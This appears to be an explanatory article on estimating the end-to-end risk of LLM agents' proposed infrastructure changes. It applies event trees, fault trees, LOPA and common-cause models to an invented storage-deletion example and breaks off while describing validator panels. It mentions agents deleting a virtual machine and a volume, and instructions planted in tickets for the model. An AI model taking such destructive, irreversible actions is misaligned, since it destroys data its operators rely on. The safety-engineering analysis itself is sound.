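# Estimating the end-to-end risk of actions that language models propose in production infrastructure

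## From a proposed action to harm: what is being estimated

Production infrastructure is the live hardware and software that run an organisation's services, including servers, databases, storage, networks and access rules. Operations staff, many of them called site reliability engineers (SREs), keep it working by monitoring measurements, responding to alerts, restarting programs, moving traffic, adding capacity and removing unused resources. Large language models now do part of this work as *agents*, which use tools to work through a task in several steps. A *proposed action* is a specific change to a live system that an agent recommends or asks to execute.

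Commercial agents differ in how much of a repair they handle. Amazon's AWS DevOps Agent starts investigating when an alert fires, compares monitoring data with recent code and deployments, and supplies a repair plan. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can also carry out the repair. It can run most Azure command-line commands within the permissions its owner grants.

Proposed actions vary in *blast radius*, meaning how much of a system an action can affect, and in *reversibility*, the probability that someone can undo it within a stated time. Clearing a cache usually slows a single service for a few minutes, because the cache holds only copies of data that the service can fetch again. Restarting a database interrupts every application that depends on it, but the database normally comes back by itself. Deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) may affect only one application, but the data can be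 lost permanently. OpenAI's GPT-5 made an irreversible mistake of this kind during the Azure tasks in *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a benchmark for tool-using agents, when it deleted a virtual machine.

The risk of an action depends on the state of the system as well as on the command. *AI in SRE*, by Google engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, gives the example of draining a cell, which takes a group of machines out of the pool that receives traffic. The risk is low on an ordinary day but high during a regional peak, when the remaining machines have little spare capacity.

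### The path from evidence to recovery

Microsoft's documentation describes how an agent handles one alert from start to finish. At 3:47 a.m., an alert fires for high memory use in a production web application. The agent queries the monitoring system and finds that memory use has climbed for two hours to 94%. It finds no recent deployment, retrieves a note that a restart fixed the same problem before, and proposes a restart. An engineer presses Approve. Software confirms that no lock protects the application, and the agent restarts it, sees that memory use is now 42%, and closes the incident.

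Errors can enter from the agent's first query onward. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, lists the usual defects in the evidence: request traces that cover only a sample of traffic, written repair procedures that lag behind the software, and tickets or logs in which an outsider can plant instructions for the model. Diagnosis adds another weakness, because the model can produce a coherent explanation that is only loosely tied to the system under investigation. For example, the fact that a restart worked last time is consistent with either a harmless glitch or a memory leak whose symptoms will return in three weeks.

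An agent can diagnose a problem correctly and still make an *unsafe proposal*, one that would cause harm if executed and not reversed. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a benchmark of loosely worded operations requests, separates two ways of overstepping. In the first, the agent stays in the right area but deletes the wrong object. In the second, it acts in somebody else's area or uses too broad a command, which can happen even when it has picked the right object.

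A *check* is anything that can stop a proposed action before it runs, such as a policy rule, a classifier, a dry run (a simulation that reports what would change) or a human approver. Its *miss rate* is the share of unsafe proposals that it lets through. An automated check covers only what somebody thought to write into it. Bilal and colleagues point out that even a flawless rule gives no guarantee when conditions fall outside its model or its evidence is stale. A human approver can notice what the rule leaves out, but works from a summary, often one the agent wrote, and possibly in the middle of the night.

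The system may change between approval and execution, or a command may fail halfway. A network change can also create temporary loops or gaps before it reaches a correct end state. A *staged rollout* limits such damage by applying the change first to a small part of the system, the *canary*, and monitoring it before going further. Monitoring can still miss harm. An engineer can see from a memory reading of 42% that the alert has cleared, but not that the restart cut off a customer order. Engineers use the term *false remediation* for a repair that fails or makes the incident worse.

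The *recovery layers*, such as delayed deletion, rollback and backups, come last. They limit or undo harm after an action runs, but they can also fail. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe rollbacks that become risky when dozens of changes are made in quick succession, because returning to the last good version may also remove security patches added since. Checks and recovery layers together are the *barriers* between a proposal and harm.

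### The storage example

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its storage bill. The agent lists the volumes that no running machine is using, checks their labels and history, judges a batch of them unused and proposes deleting them. One volume in the batch holds the working data of a job that runs at the end of each quarter, so it is idle between runs and appears unused.

In this example, severe harm is the permanent loss of live data. It happens only if four barriers all fail: an automated policy check on the proposal, a human approver who reads the list, a delayed-deletion window during which a deleted volume can still be restored, and a backup.

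Existing products resemble parts of this story. AWS sells a rule-based feature, with no language model in it, that recommends deleting volumes that have gone 32 days or more without a machine attached. Customers can set it to run every day, and it takes a snapshot (a copy of the disk at one moment) before each deletion. AWS also offers a delayed-deletion window. According to AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?*, deleted volumes stay recoverable for one to seven days, but only if the customer has set up a retention rule. Before AWS extended the bin to volumes in November 2025, its guidance in *How do I restore my deleted Amazon EBS volume or snapshot?* was that a deleted volume could not be restored without a snapshot. Even with a snapshot, the customer could lose whatever the system had written since it was taken, according to AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025).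 Microsoft avoids this path to harm by blocking its agent from running delete commands, which also means the agent cannot do this job.

These barriers may not protect the quarterly volume. It passes a 32-day idleness rule for most of the quarter, and its owner may not notice it is gone until weeks after a seven-day window has closed. The same rare use leads the agent to misjudge the volume, lets the deletion pass the check, and delays discovery until after the window. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause defeats several barriers at once, so the number of barriers is a poor guide to the protection they give. A snapshot taken just before deletion would still save the data, provided nobody deletes old snapshots as well.

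### Probability together with severity

The standard definition of risk in engineering comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, they wrote, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a damage:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

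For the storage example, the list might include a volume restored from the bin after an hour of disruption, a volume restored from an old backup with a week of data missing, and a volume that is never recovered.

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million euros has the same expected value as a certain loss of a thousand, but few companies would treat them alike. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* mainly defines risk as expected value, but adds a curve showing how likely the damage is to exceed each level, because many small losses and a few enormous ones can have the same average. *End-to-end risk* keeps probability and severity separate. It is the probability, per proposed action or per year, that harm of a stated severity occurs despite all the barriers meant to prevent it. This figure can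 support a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

Kaplan and Garrick also reserve a line in their list of scenarios for those nobody has thought of, and they insist on giving that line a probability too. They distinguish frequency, which comes from repeated trials, from probability, which expresses a state of knowledge. When an agent has little operating history, much of the estimate will be a probability rather than a frequency.

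### Which rate, and of what

A harm rate is nearly useless for comparing two systems unless its unit is stated. An agent might make 10,000 proposals in a year, of which checks stop 9,000, and one of the 1,000 that run destroys data. The harm rate is then one in 10,000 per proposal, one in 1,000 per executed action, and one per year. If tighter checks stopped another 500 harmless proposals, the rate per executed action would double to one in 500, although the company would lose the same amount of data.

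Industrial safety engineers face the same choice of units. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, consider a valve system that must open when gas pressure climbs too high. Each such event is a demand on the system, and

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand.

If the tolerable hazard rate is 0.01 failures per year, the system may fail on 5 in 1,000 demands when two arrive each year, but on only 5 in 10,000 when twenty do. For an agent, a demand is an unsafe proposal, and a failure is an unsafe proposal that gets past every barrier. If a company lets its agent propose ten times as many changes of the same quality, its barriers must therefore let through one-tenth the fraction of unsafe proposals to keep annual risk the same.

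Published tests of agents mostly report task success rather than harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 models on 201 tasks and recorded both whether each run met the user's goal and whether it did collateral damage. The models met the goal in 89.2% of runs and caused damage in 15.2%. Of the successful runs, 12.8% caused damage. That share was 4.1% on the 156 tasks with unambiguous instructions, so vague requests account for much of the damage in successful runs, but not all of it. None of these percentages is an end-to-end risk, because the tasks contain deliberate traps and the figures describe the agent's conduct without the approver, the window and the backup that might limit harm in production.

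Other researchers have begun to report the two quantities together. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai and Yu, 2026) reports a recovery rate of 87.4% and a collateral damage rate of 5.2% for its repair system. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure networks, uses the term "dangerous success" for a run that gets the new service working but damages something else. Its target probability for collateral damage is around one in 100,000, taken from telephone-grade reliability, and an agent that improves its success rate from 95% to 97% may be no closer to that target.

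### The harm of not acting

A company could eliminate harm from its agent's actions by refusing every proposal, but its outages would then last until a person fixed them. Kaplan and Garrick, writing about nuclear reactors, made the general point that every alternative, including doing nothing, needs its own risk analysis. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) includes such alternatives in the agent's decision, which is whether to execute a repair, pass the incident to a person, gather more evidence or deliberately hold back. The goal is to get the best result over a sequence of these choices while keeping risk under a limit.

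Checks also take time. Cai and Yu's simulation step adds only about eight seconds to a recovery. Waking an engineer takes longer, and every extra minute of an outage harms users. In the storage example, by contrast, waiting a week costs only a week's storage fees. A miss rate that is tolerable for an urgent restart may therefore be indefensible for a deletion that could have waited.

### Autonomy levels

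The number of barriers a proposal meets depends on the *autonomy level*, which is how much of the monitoring, investigating, approving and executing is left to the agent. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Google's scale, which has five levels.

| Level | Left to software | Left to people |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Watching for alerts | Everything else |
| L1, assisted | Watching and investigating | Approving the change, making it, choosing any further steps |
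| L2, partial | Watching, investigating, making the change | Approving the change, choosing any further steps |
| L3, high | All of that, and the approval | Choosing any further steps |
| L4, full | Everything | Nothing |

The accompanying text describes every activity at L0, including monitoring, as human-driven. Moving from L0 to L1 requires little more than having the tools. The paper treats the step from L2 to L3 as the critical one, because the agent then changes live systems without anyone's consent, though only in well-defined situations. At L4 it also plans a series of actions, monitors the results and adjusts the plan. In the storage example, going from L2 to L3 removes the human approver, which reduces the number of barriers from four to three.

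The level in force may differ from the recommended one. Microsoft offers a Review mode and an Autonomous mode, which correspond roughly to L2 and L3. It advises Review for production incidents, yet new incident response plans default to Autonomous. Microsoft also suggests watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks and then automating the patterns that staff consistently approve, but staff who consistently approve a pattern might still miss a problem like the quarterly volume.

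### Where the evidence is thin

Bilal and colleagues asked whether assurance keeps pace with the authority that operators give agents. They searched 16 families of sources, mainly for work published between January 2020 and August 2026, and found 4,886 records. After removing duplicates and screening for relevance, they kept 185. Only 28 of these directly evaluate a language model on an operations task, and only 13 of the 28 describe working systems rather than benchmarks, frameworks or safety studies. The other 157 cover older operational tools, methods from other fields, and standards.

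Eight of the 13 systems only read and diagnose, and six of those have evidence from production settings. The other five can propose or execute changes within limits, and the evidence for four of them comes from test environments. No system has independent assurance for broad closed-loop control, and no evaluation covers the full chain of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback. The authors conclude that evidence is comparatively strong for read-only assistance and diagnosis and much less complete for systems that change things. They propose an "assurance contract" that sets the controls required for each level of authority.

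Bilal and colleagues base their finding of a gap on only thirteen systems and call it a qualitative judgement. They did not have two people screen each record independently, and they acknowledge that companies run agents that no paper describes. Google, for example, reports an agent that already repairs minor incidents on its own. Still, the lack of a full-chain test is a serious gap for anyone who wants an end-to-end figure, because the figure has to come from separate evidence about each stage. Bilal and colleagues also caution that a study of a network verifier can justify using it as a check, but cannot show that an agent has worked safely with that check in place.

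## Combining the stages: event trees and fault trees

Reliability engineers use two kinds of diagram to combine figures for each stage into an end-to-end estimate. An *event tree* starts from one initiating event, here an unsafe proposal, and works forward through the barriers to every possible outcome. A *fault tree* starts from the harm, here the permanent loss of live data, and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

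### The reactor safety study

Fault trees have been used in safety work for longer than event trees. Bell Telephone Laboratories first used them in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, according to lecture slides by Rausand (2005). Event trees were adapted from the decision trees that business analysts drew to plan under uncertainty.

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) combined event trees and fault trees on a large scale to estimate accident risk at American nuclear power plants for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The plants had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, so there were no meltdowns from which to calculate a rate. Over three years, a team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT instead used event trees to lay out the accident sequences and fault trees to estimate each safety system's failure probability from data on pumps, pipes, valves, operator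 errors and maintenance errors. The team estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a one in 200 chance each year with 100 reactors running.

Critics attacked the calculations. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history of the project, says that limited data made the results uncertain and that the executive summary presented them too confidently. An outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the methodology but sharply criticised the study. Risk estimates for agents could easily be overconfident in the same way, because a tree gives an equally precise answer whether its inputs are measurements or guesses.

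The 1975 team also warned against multiplying its result by 1,000 to predict the risk from 1,000 future reactors, because those reactors would differ from the ones it had analysed. A company that replaces the model inside its agent has a similar problem, because last year's figures come from the old model.

### Forward from an unsafe proposal

To draw an event tree, an analyst writes the initiating event on the left and the barriers across the top, roughly in the order they act. A line from the initiating event splits at each barrier, upward if the barrier works and downward if it fails. Each route from left to right is a *sequence* with its own outcome.

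NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the reactor study, begins with a broken pipe and five safety functions that can each work or fail, which gives 2⁵ = 32 sequences. The analysts then remove the sequences that make no physical sense. For example, if emergency cooling fails at the start, the core melts whether or not the later phase of cooling would have worked. For a large pipe break in one type of reactor, this reduced roughly 4,000 sequences to about 150.

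The four barriers in the storage example would give 16 sequences, of which only five make sense. A proposal stopped by the policy check never reaches the approver, and a volume restored from the deletion window doesn't need a backup.

The following numbers are invented. The agent makes 10,000 proposals a year, each concerning one volume, and 2% of them are unsafe. The policy check misses 20% of the unsafe proposals, and the human approves half of those it misses. The deletion window fails to save 10% of the volumes wrongly deleted, and the backup fails for 5% of those.

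| Outcome of an unsafe proposal | Calculation | Probability per proposal | Expected number a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check stops it | 0.02 × 0.8 | 0.016 | 160 |
| Human rejects it | 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.002 | 20 |
| Volume deleted, then restored from the window | 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.0018 | 18 |
| Outage, then repair from backup | 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.00019 | 1.9 |
| Permanent loss | 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

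The other 9,800 proposals are safe. The probability of permanent loss is one in 100,000 per proposal, so 10,000 proposals a year give 0.1 expected losses. The chance of at least one loss in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5%. This is slightly below 10% because a year can have more than one loss.

The lesser harm, an outage that ends with a repair from backup, happens about twice a year, or 19 times as often as permanent loss, so it is useful as a warning. A company might wait a decade for its first permanent loss, but six of these outages in one year would give it good reason to think one of its earlier figures was wrong.

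None of the failures in the example is rare or, on its own, very harmful. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) argue that a combination of likely and nearly harmless events is often more dangerous than a single improbable disaster.

### What the multiplication assumes

The calculation rests on the chain rule of probability. Let U be an unsafe proposal, M a miss by the policy check, A approval by the human, W failure of the window and B failure of the backup. Then

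P(U, M, A, W, B) = P(U) × P(M | U) × P(A | U, M) × P(W | U, M, A) × P(B | U, M, A, W)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The rule is exact, however closely the events depend on one another. But it needs the right inputs. The 0.5 for the human must be the approval rate for unsafe proposals that the policy check has already missed. A company that tests its approvers on a random mix of unsafe proposals measures P(A | U) instead. If it puts that rate into the formula, it assumes that the two checks fail independently, so that the proposals the policy check misses are no harder for a person to spot than the rest. If approvers in fact let through 90% of them, the expected number of permanent losses rises from 0.1 to 0.18 a year.

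An event tree can handle dependence if the analyst sets each branch's probability according to the path leading to it. In an example from the NRC appendix, one type of reactor has a single control system that starts both the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air and the equipment that removes heat. If the first has worked, the start signal must have arrived, so the analyst leaves a missing signal out of the failure probability for the second. If the first has failed, a missing signal may be the reason, so the analyst has to include it.

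Studies of agents often multiply rates in the same way. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that an agent with 99% accuracy per step completes a 100-step task 36.6% of the time, on the stated assumption that errors are independent. If errors tend to cluster in the same runs, that figure is too low, because more of the other runs finish without errors. But when the failures of a row of barriers tend to occur together, multiplying their rates underestimates the chance of permanent loss.

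### Backward from the harm

A fault tree starts with the *top event*, the harm under study. The analyst identifies its possible immediate causes, then the possible causes of each of those, and stops at failures simple enough to estimate. The levels are connected by *gates*: an AND gate requires all of its inputs to occur, while an OR gate requires at least one. If two inputs are independent and have probabilities a and b, an AND gate gives ab and an OR gate gives a + b − ab, which is close to a + b when both are small.

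The simplest fault tree for the storage example has one AND gate joining the five failures, and it gives the same probability as the event tree, 0.00001. The tree becomes more informative when the analyst breaks failures into their causes. The backup might fail because nobody made a copy (say 0.03) or because the copy is unreadable (say 0.02). An OR gate combines these into 0.0494, close to the 0.05 in the event tree.

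A *cut set* is a combination of basic failures that is enough to cause the top event. It is *minimal* if every member is necessary. Suppose that the policy check and the deletion window both rely on the volume's label. The check can miss an unsafe proposal because of a fault in its own rule (P) or because somebody mislabelled the volume (L). The window can fail because the owner notices too late (N) or because the same wrong label excludes the volume from the retention rule. With multiplication standing for AND and addition for OR,

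top event = U·A·B·(P + L)·(N + L) = U·A·B·L + U·A·B·P·N

The other products disappear because any combination that contains U, A, B and L is already sufficient. That leaves two minimal cut sets. One has five failures, and the other has four because a wrong label defeats two barriers at once. The NRC analysts found the same kind of weakness in a water tank that supplied three separate safety systems. The tank appeared in the fault tree of each system, and combining the trees showed that one failure could disable all three.

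Event trees and fault trees both leave things out. Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that a fault tree contains only the faults its author considers realistic. It also treats every event as either happening or not, so the analysis must separately include a restore that recovers all but the last week of data.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that classical risk assessment expects analysts to identify most failure modes in advance, whereas a language model can fail in ways that hide the error in its output. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, add that engineers cannot divide a neural network into components with known failure rates, the way they divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers. They recommend estimating probabilities in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude,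 rather than as precise values.

This objection is weaker for the storage example than for AI in general. The policy rule, the deletion window and the backup are conventional software, which engineers know how to break down. The analyst doesn't need to break down the model and can treat an unsafe proposal as a single event with a measured rate. But that rate holds only for the kind of work on which it was measured, and "about one in 100,000, perhaps ten times more or less" would be a more honest answer than 0.00001.

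### Expected loss by severity class

To compare outcomes of different severity, an analyst can multiply the frequency of each by its cost and add the results. The costs below are also invented.

| Outcome | Expected number a year | Cost of each | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored from the window | 18 | €500 | €9,000 |
| Outage, then repair from backup | 1.9 | €20,000 | €38,000 |
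| Permanent loss | 0.1 | €2,000,000 | €200,000 |
| Total | | | €247,000 |

The total is useful for deciding where to spend money. Halving the backup's failure rate would save about €100,000 a year, far more than eliminating every restore from the window.

The total of €247,000 is misleading as a forecast because hardly any year costs close to that. In about nine years out of ten there is no permanent loss, and the company pays about €47,000. In the remaining years it pays more than €2 million, which a small company might not survive. The average hides these rare large losses by spreading them over the years in which they do not happen.

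The NRC study avoided this by reporting the probability of exceeding each level of harm. It put the chance of an accident with ten or more deaths at one in 3 million per plant per year, with 100 or more at one in 10 million, and with 1,000 or more at one in 100 million. The most likely core melt would kill nobody. For the storage example, the same method gives an 86% chance each year of at least one incident costing €20,000 or more, and a 9.5% chance of at least one costing €2 million.

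### Layers of protection analysis

*Layers of protection analysis* (LOPA), a shorter method used in the chemical industry, follows one cause to one consequence at a time, which amounts to a single path through an event tree. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Overview of Conditional Modifiers*, LOPA combines the frequency of the cause, the failure probabilities of the protective layers and the severity of the consequence under deliberately conservative rules. Analysts can also include a *conditional modifier*, such as the probability that anyone is nearby when gas escapes. For a deleted volume, the equivalent would be the probability that nobody can rebuild the data from another source.

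Analysts can also use LOPA to work out how reliable any additional protection must be. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes doing this by comparing the tolerable frequency of harm with the expected frequency. In the storage example, the agent makes 200 unsafe proposals a year. If the company will accept one permanent loss in 100 years, its barriers together may fail to stop at most 0.01 / 200 = 0.00005 of those proposals. The existing four fail to stop 0.0005, so the company needs another tenfold reduction.

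Not every safeguard counts towards that reduction. AIChE's *LOPA* sets three conditions for a layer of protection:

- It is effective, meaning that it prevents the consequence when it works as designed.
- It is independent of the initiating event and of the components of other layers.
- It is auditable, so that somebody can confirm that it works.

A safeguard may meet these conditions in one scenario and not in another, as the consultancy Primatech notes. Practitioners also normally expect a layer to reduce risk at least tenfold. By that standard, neither the policy check (0.2) nor the human (0.5) counts as a layer on its own. An analyst who leaves both out gets 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 permanent loss a year, ten times the event-tree figure. The company could close this gap by testing the check and the human as a pair. If the pair lets through no more than one unsafe proposal in ten, it counts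 as one layer, and the test result already reflects any tendency of the two to miss the same proposals.

LOPA has known difficulties with safeguards that depend on people. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), covers alarms that need a human response and puts those with a failure probability of 0.1 or more in a separate, low-integrity class. In a presentation on human factors, HSE (2016) warned that LOPA is poorly suited to complex systems and that an operator's independence is hard to demonstrate, since the same person may both run the process and respond when it goes wrong. It is similarly hard to show that an approver is independent if they rely on the agent's own summary.

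### Failure on demand in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. According to Ladkin (2008), the HSE uses it to judge whether a company has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which English law requires. The standard defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) for safety functions. For a function that acts once a year or less, the level depends on its probability of failure on demand. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists SIL 1 as 0.01 up to 0.1 and SIL 2 as 0.001 up to 0.01. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 is 0.00001 up to 0.0001.

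A check's miss rate can't be read directly from this scale, because the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead when demands are frequent. The policy check in the example faces 200 unsafe proposals a year, so SIL 1 requires fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour, or about 0.09 a year. If every miss counts as a dangerous failure, the check could miss only about one unsafe proposal in 2,300, but it misses one in five. The backup is closer to the low-demand case because the company needs it only about twice a year, and its failure probability of 0.05 would fall within the SIL 1 band.

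A system also needs more than a good failure rate to earn a level. The engineering company ABB explains that assessors must consider the system's architecture and its *systematic capability*, which concerns protection against faults built into the design rather than failures from wear. Nearly all of a language model's errors come from built-in faults.

### Could a language-model check qualify?

Suppose the company tries to get the tenfold reduction it still needs from a second language model, which reads every proposed deletion and can block it. To count as a layer under LOPA, this reviewer must miss at most one in ten of the unsafe proposals that reach it and must meet the three conditions.

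A reviewer's effectiveness depends partly on permissions. A reviewer that only posts a warning leaves the decision to somebody else, so the software has to refuse any deletion that the reviewer rejects. Effectiveness also depends on what the reviewer can see. With 32 days of usage data, even an excellent model cannot recognise a volume that a job uses once a quarter, though with a year of data it might. The same reviewer could therefore qualify for deletions in the wrong team's account but not for deletions of rarely used volumes.

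Independence is harder to establish. A reviewer that runs on the agent's own model and reads the agent's explanation shares components with the initiating event, which LOPA forbids. A different model that queries the storage system directly is more plausibly independent, although both models may still accept the same wrong explanation. Patel and colleagues calculate that a majority vote among five model runs, each wrong 5% of the time, is wrong only 0.11% of the time. But they assume that errors are independent, mainly because the runs use different random seeds and sampling settings. Different seeds would not prevent a shared error if all five runs read the same wrong label.

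Auditing a model is partly easier than auditing a human. The company can log every decision and insert known unsafe proposals at any hour without tiring anyone. But the results apply only to one version of the model, with one set of instructions and one kind of input. Patel and colleagues warn that a model that is 99% accurate today may be only 95% accurate on slightly different inputs tomorrow. The company would have to lock the version and repeat the tests after every change.

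A LOPA analyst could therefore credit a language-model check with about the tenfold reduction expected of any layer, provided the check covers a specific, well-tested scenario. The analyst would give no credit to a general-purpose reviewer that shares the agent's model and evidence, even if it stopped many bad proposals in practice. For the storage job, keeping each pre-deletion snapshot for a year would be easier to defend as a layer, because it does not depend on a person or model recognising the quarterly volume.

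## When one cause defeats several barriers

The estimate of one permanent loss per 100,000 proposals assumes that the barriers in the storage example fail independently, but a common-cause failure can defeat several of them at once. In a lecture on such failures, Zio (2025) gives the example of the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, which burned cables serving several safety systems. Zio warns that analysts who ignore common-cause failures grossly underestimate risk, because these failures are the main way that highly redundant systems fail.

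An analyst who knows about a shared cause, such as the wrong label that defeated both the policy check and the deletion window, can draw it in the fault tree. Common-cause models cover the remaining dependencies, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says may be significant but do not appear in the event and fault trees. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the first guideline on modelling these dependencies was the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

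### The beta-factor model

The *beta factor*, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of unsafe proposals, and a fifth of those misses have a shared cause, so β = 0.2. Both checks then miss the same 2% of unsafe proposals for the shared reason, and each misses another 8% for reasons of its own. If Q is the miss rate of each check, the chance that both miss is

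βQ + ((1 − β)Q)² = 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264

or about 2.6%, compared with 1% for independent checks. Adding a third check of the same kind would reduce this only to 2.05%, whereas a third independent check would reduce 1% to 0.1%. The model is pessimistic here, because it assumes that the shared cause defeats every check at once. A real cause might defeat two and leave the third working.

For hardware, β is usually small. *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, from exida, gives the IEC 61508 ranges as 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics and 0.01 to 0.1 for field equipment. A company cannot use those values for a language model or a human approver, so it has to give both checks the same unsafe proposals and count how many get past both.

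Two checks can also fail together without sharing any part. Suppose both checks catch the easy half of unsafe proposals, and each misses 20% of the hard half, with independent errors on each proposal. Each check then misses 10% overall, but both miss 0.5 × 0.2² = 2%, twice the 1% given by multiplying their overall miss rates. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that differences in difficulty are enough to make independently written programs fail together, as Yang (2026) notes in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of stacked checks on agents' actions.

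### Bounds that need no assumption about independence

Even without an estimate of β, the individual failure rates limit the joint one. Two barriers cannot both fail more often than the better one fails. If their failure probabilities are a and b, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

For the two checks that each miss 10%, the joint miss rate lies somewhere between 0 and 10%.

In the storage example, 2% of proposals are unsafe and the most reliable barrier is the backup, which fails 5% of the time. The probability of permanent loss is therefore at most 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 per proposal, a hundred times the independent figure. Losses would reach this upper bound, an expected ten a year instead of 0.1, if the other three barriers failed for every volume whose backup was unusable. The lower bound is zero, because the four failures might never coincide.

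This range is too wide for the company to judge whether its agent is safe enough, but it does help the company set priorities. Halving the backup's failure rate would halve the upper bound, while halving the policy check's miss rate would not change it.

### The storage example with two dependencies

To get a figure between these extremes, the analyst has to look for specific ways in which the barriers depend on one another.

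The policy check and the human approver both read the volume's label. If somebody has labelled a live volume "temporary", the policy check passes the unsafe proposal and the approver sees the same wrong label. Approvers might then accept 90% of the unsafe proposals that the check misses. If the check misses 20% of unsafe proposals and approvers would accept 40% of those it catches, a test of approvers on a random mix of unsafe proposals could still show a 50% acceptance rate (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5).

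Deleting a volume also deletes any backups stored on it, as happened when an agent deleted a PocketOS volume. Suppose that one volume in ten stores its own backup, and that backups stored elsewhere fail 5% of the time. If a volume is deleted, the probability that its backup fails is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. An ordinary restore test would not reveal the dependence, because the volume still exists during the test.

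| Version of the example | Approval after a miss | Backup failure | Permanent loss per proposal | Expected losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent barriers | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| Approver sees the same wrong label | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.000018 | 0.18 |
| Some backups are also on the deleted volume | 0.9 | 0.145 | 0.000052 | 0.52 |

The full calculation is 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.145 ≈ 0.00005, about five times the first figure. The company should now expect a permanent loss about every two years rather than every ten. To meet its target of one loss in 100 years, it needs roughly a fiftyfold reduction instead of a tenfold one. Moving the misplaced backups to separate storage would cut expected losses from 0.52 to 0.18 a year without changing the agent or its checks.

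The backup problem also raises the upper bound. With the backup failing 14.5% of the time, the deletion window becomes the most reliable barrier, and the bound doubles to 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. The bounds hold whether or not the barriers fail independently, but only if the failure rates are those that apply after a real deletion.

Even 0.00005 could be too low, because it is based on the assumption that the deletion window fails independently of the checks. The volumes that get past both checks may be mostly rarely used ones, like the quarterly volume, whose owners notice a deletion late. If the window failed for half of these volumes, the company could expect 2.6 permanent losses a year.

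### When dependence helps

Positive dependence between failures can increase or decrease risk. If the individual failure rates stay the same, it makes redundant barriers less effective but increases the reliability of a chain in which every step must succeed.

Two failures with probabilities a and b show why. Let c be their covariance, the amount by which their joint probability exceeds the product ab. Then

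P(both fail) = ab + c

P(neither fails) = 1 − a − b + (ab + c) = (1 − a)(1 − b) + c

The same c appears in both lines. When failures coincide more often, there are also more occasions when nothing fails. A positive c therefore increases the risk with redundant barriers, where harm requires both to fail, but increases the chance of success in a chain, which succeeds only if neither step fails.

For longer sequences, the chain rule gives the same result under a slightly stronger condition. If earlier failures never make the next failure less likely, the chance that all the barriers fail is at least the product of their failure rates. Likewise, if earlier successes never make the next success less likely, the chance that every step succeeds is at least the product of the success rates.

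The way errors are distributed across runs can greatly change how often a long chain succeeds. Patel and colleagues' 100-step task, with 99% accuracy per step, succeeds 36.6% of the time if errors are independent. It would succeed 99% of the time if all the errors fell in the same 1% of runs, and never if every run contained exactly one error.

The rule also applies to false alarms, since one alarm is enough to stop a harmless proposal. Two checks that each block 10% of harmless proposals block 19% between them if they are independent, but 17.4% if β = 0.2. Similar checks therefore block fewer harmless proposals than different ones, but they also give less protection.

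### A panel of model validators

Some people who design checks for agents try to control dependence directly. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which a panel of language models votes on each change to cloud infrastructure. The agent submits the change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards and a record of its evidence. Software then picks two, four or seven validators, depending on the risk. The validators use different models and have specialist roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer. The change goes ahead only if the weighted votes pass a threshold and no specialist with veto power objects with high confidence.

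To keep validators with similar weaknesses off the same panel, He and Yu calculate a correlation for each pair:

ρᵢⱼ = Cov(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) / √(Var(Fᵢ) × Var(Fⱼ))

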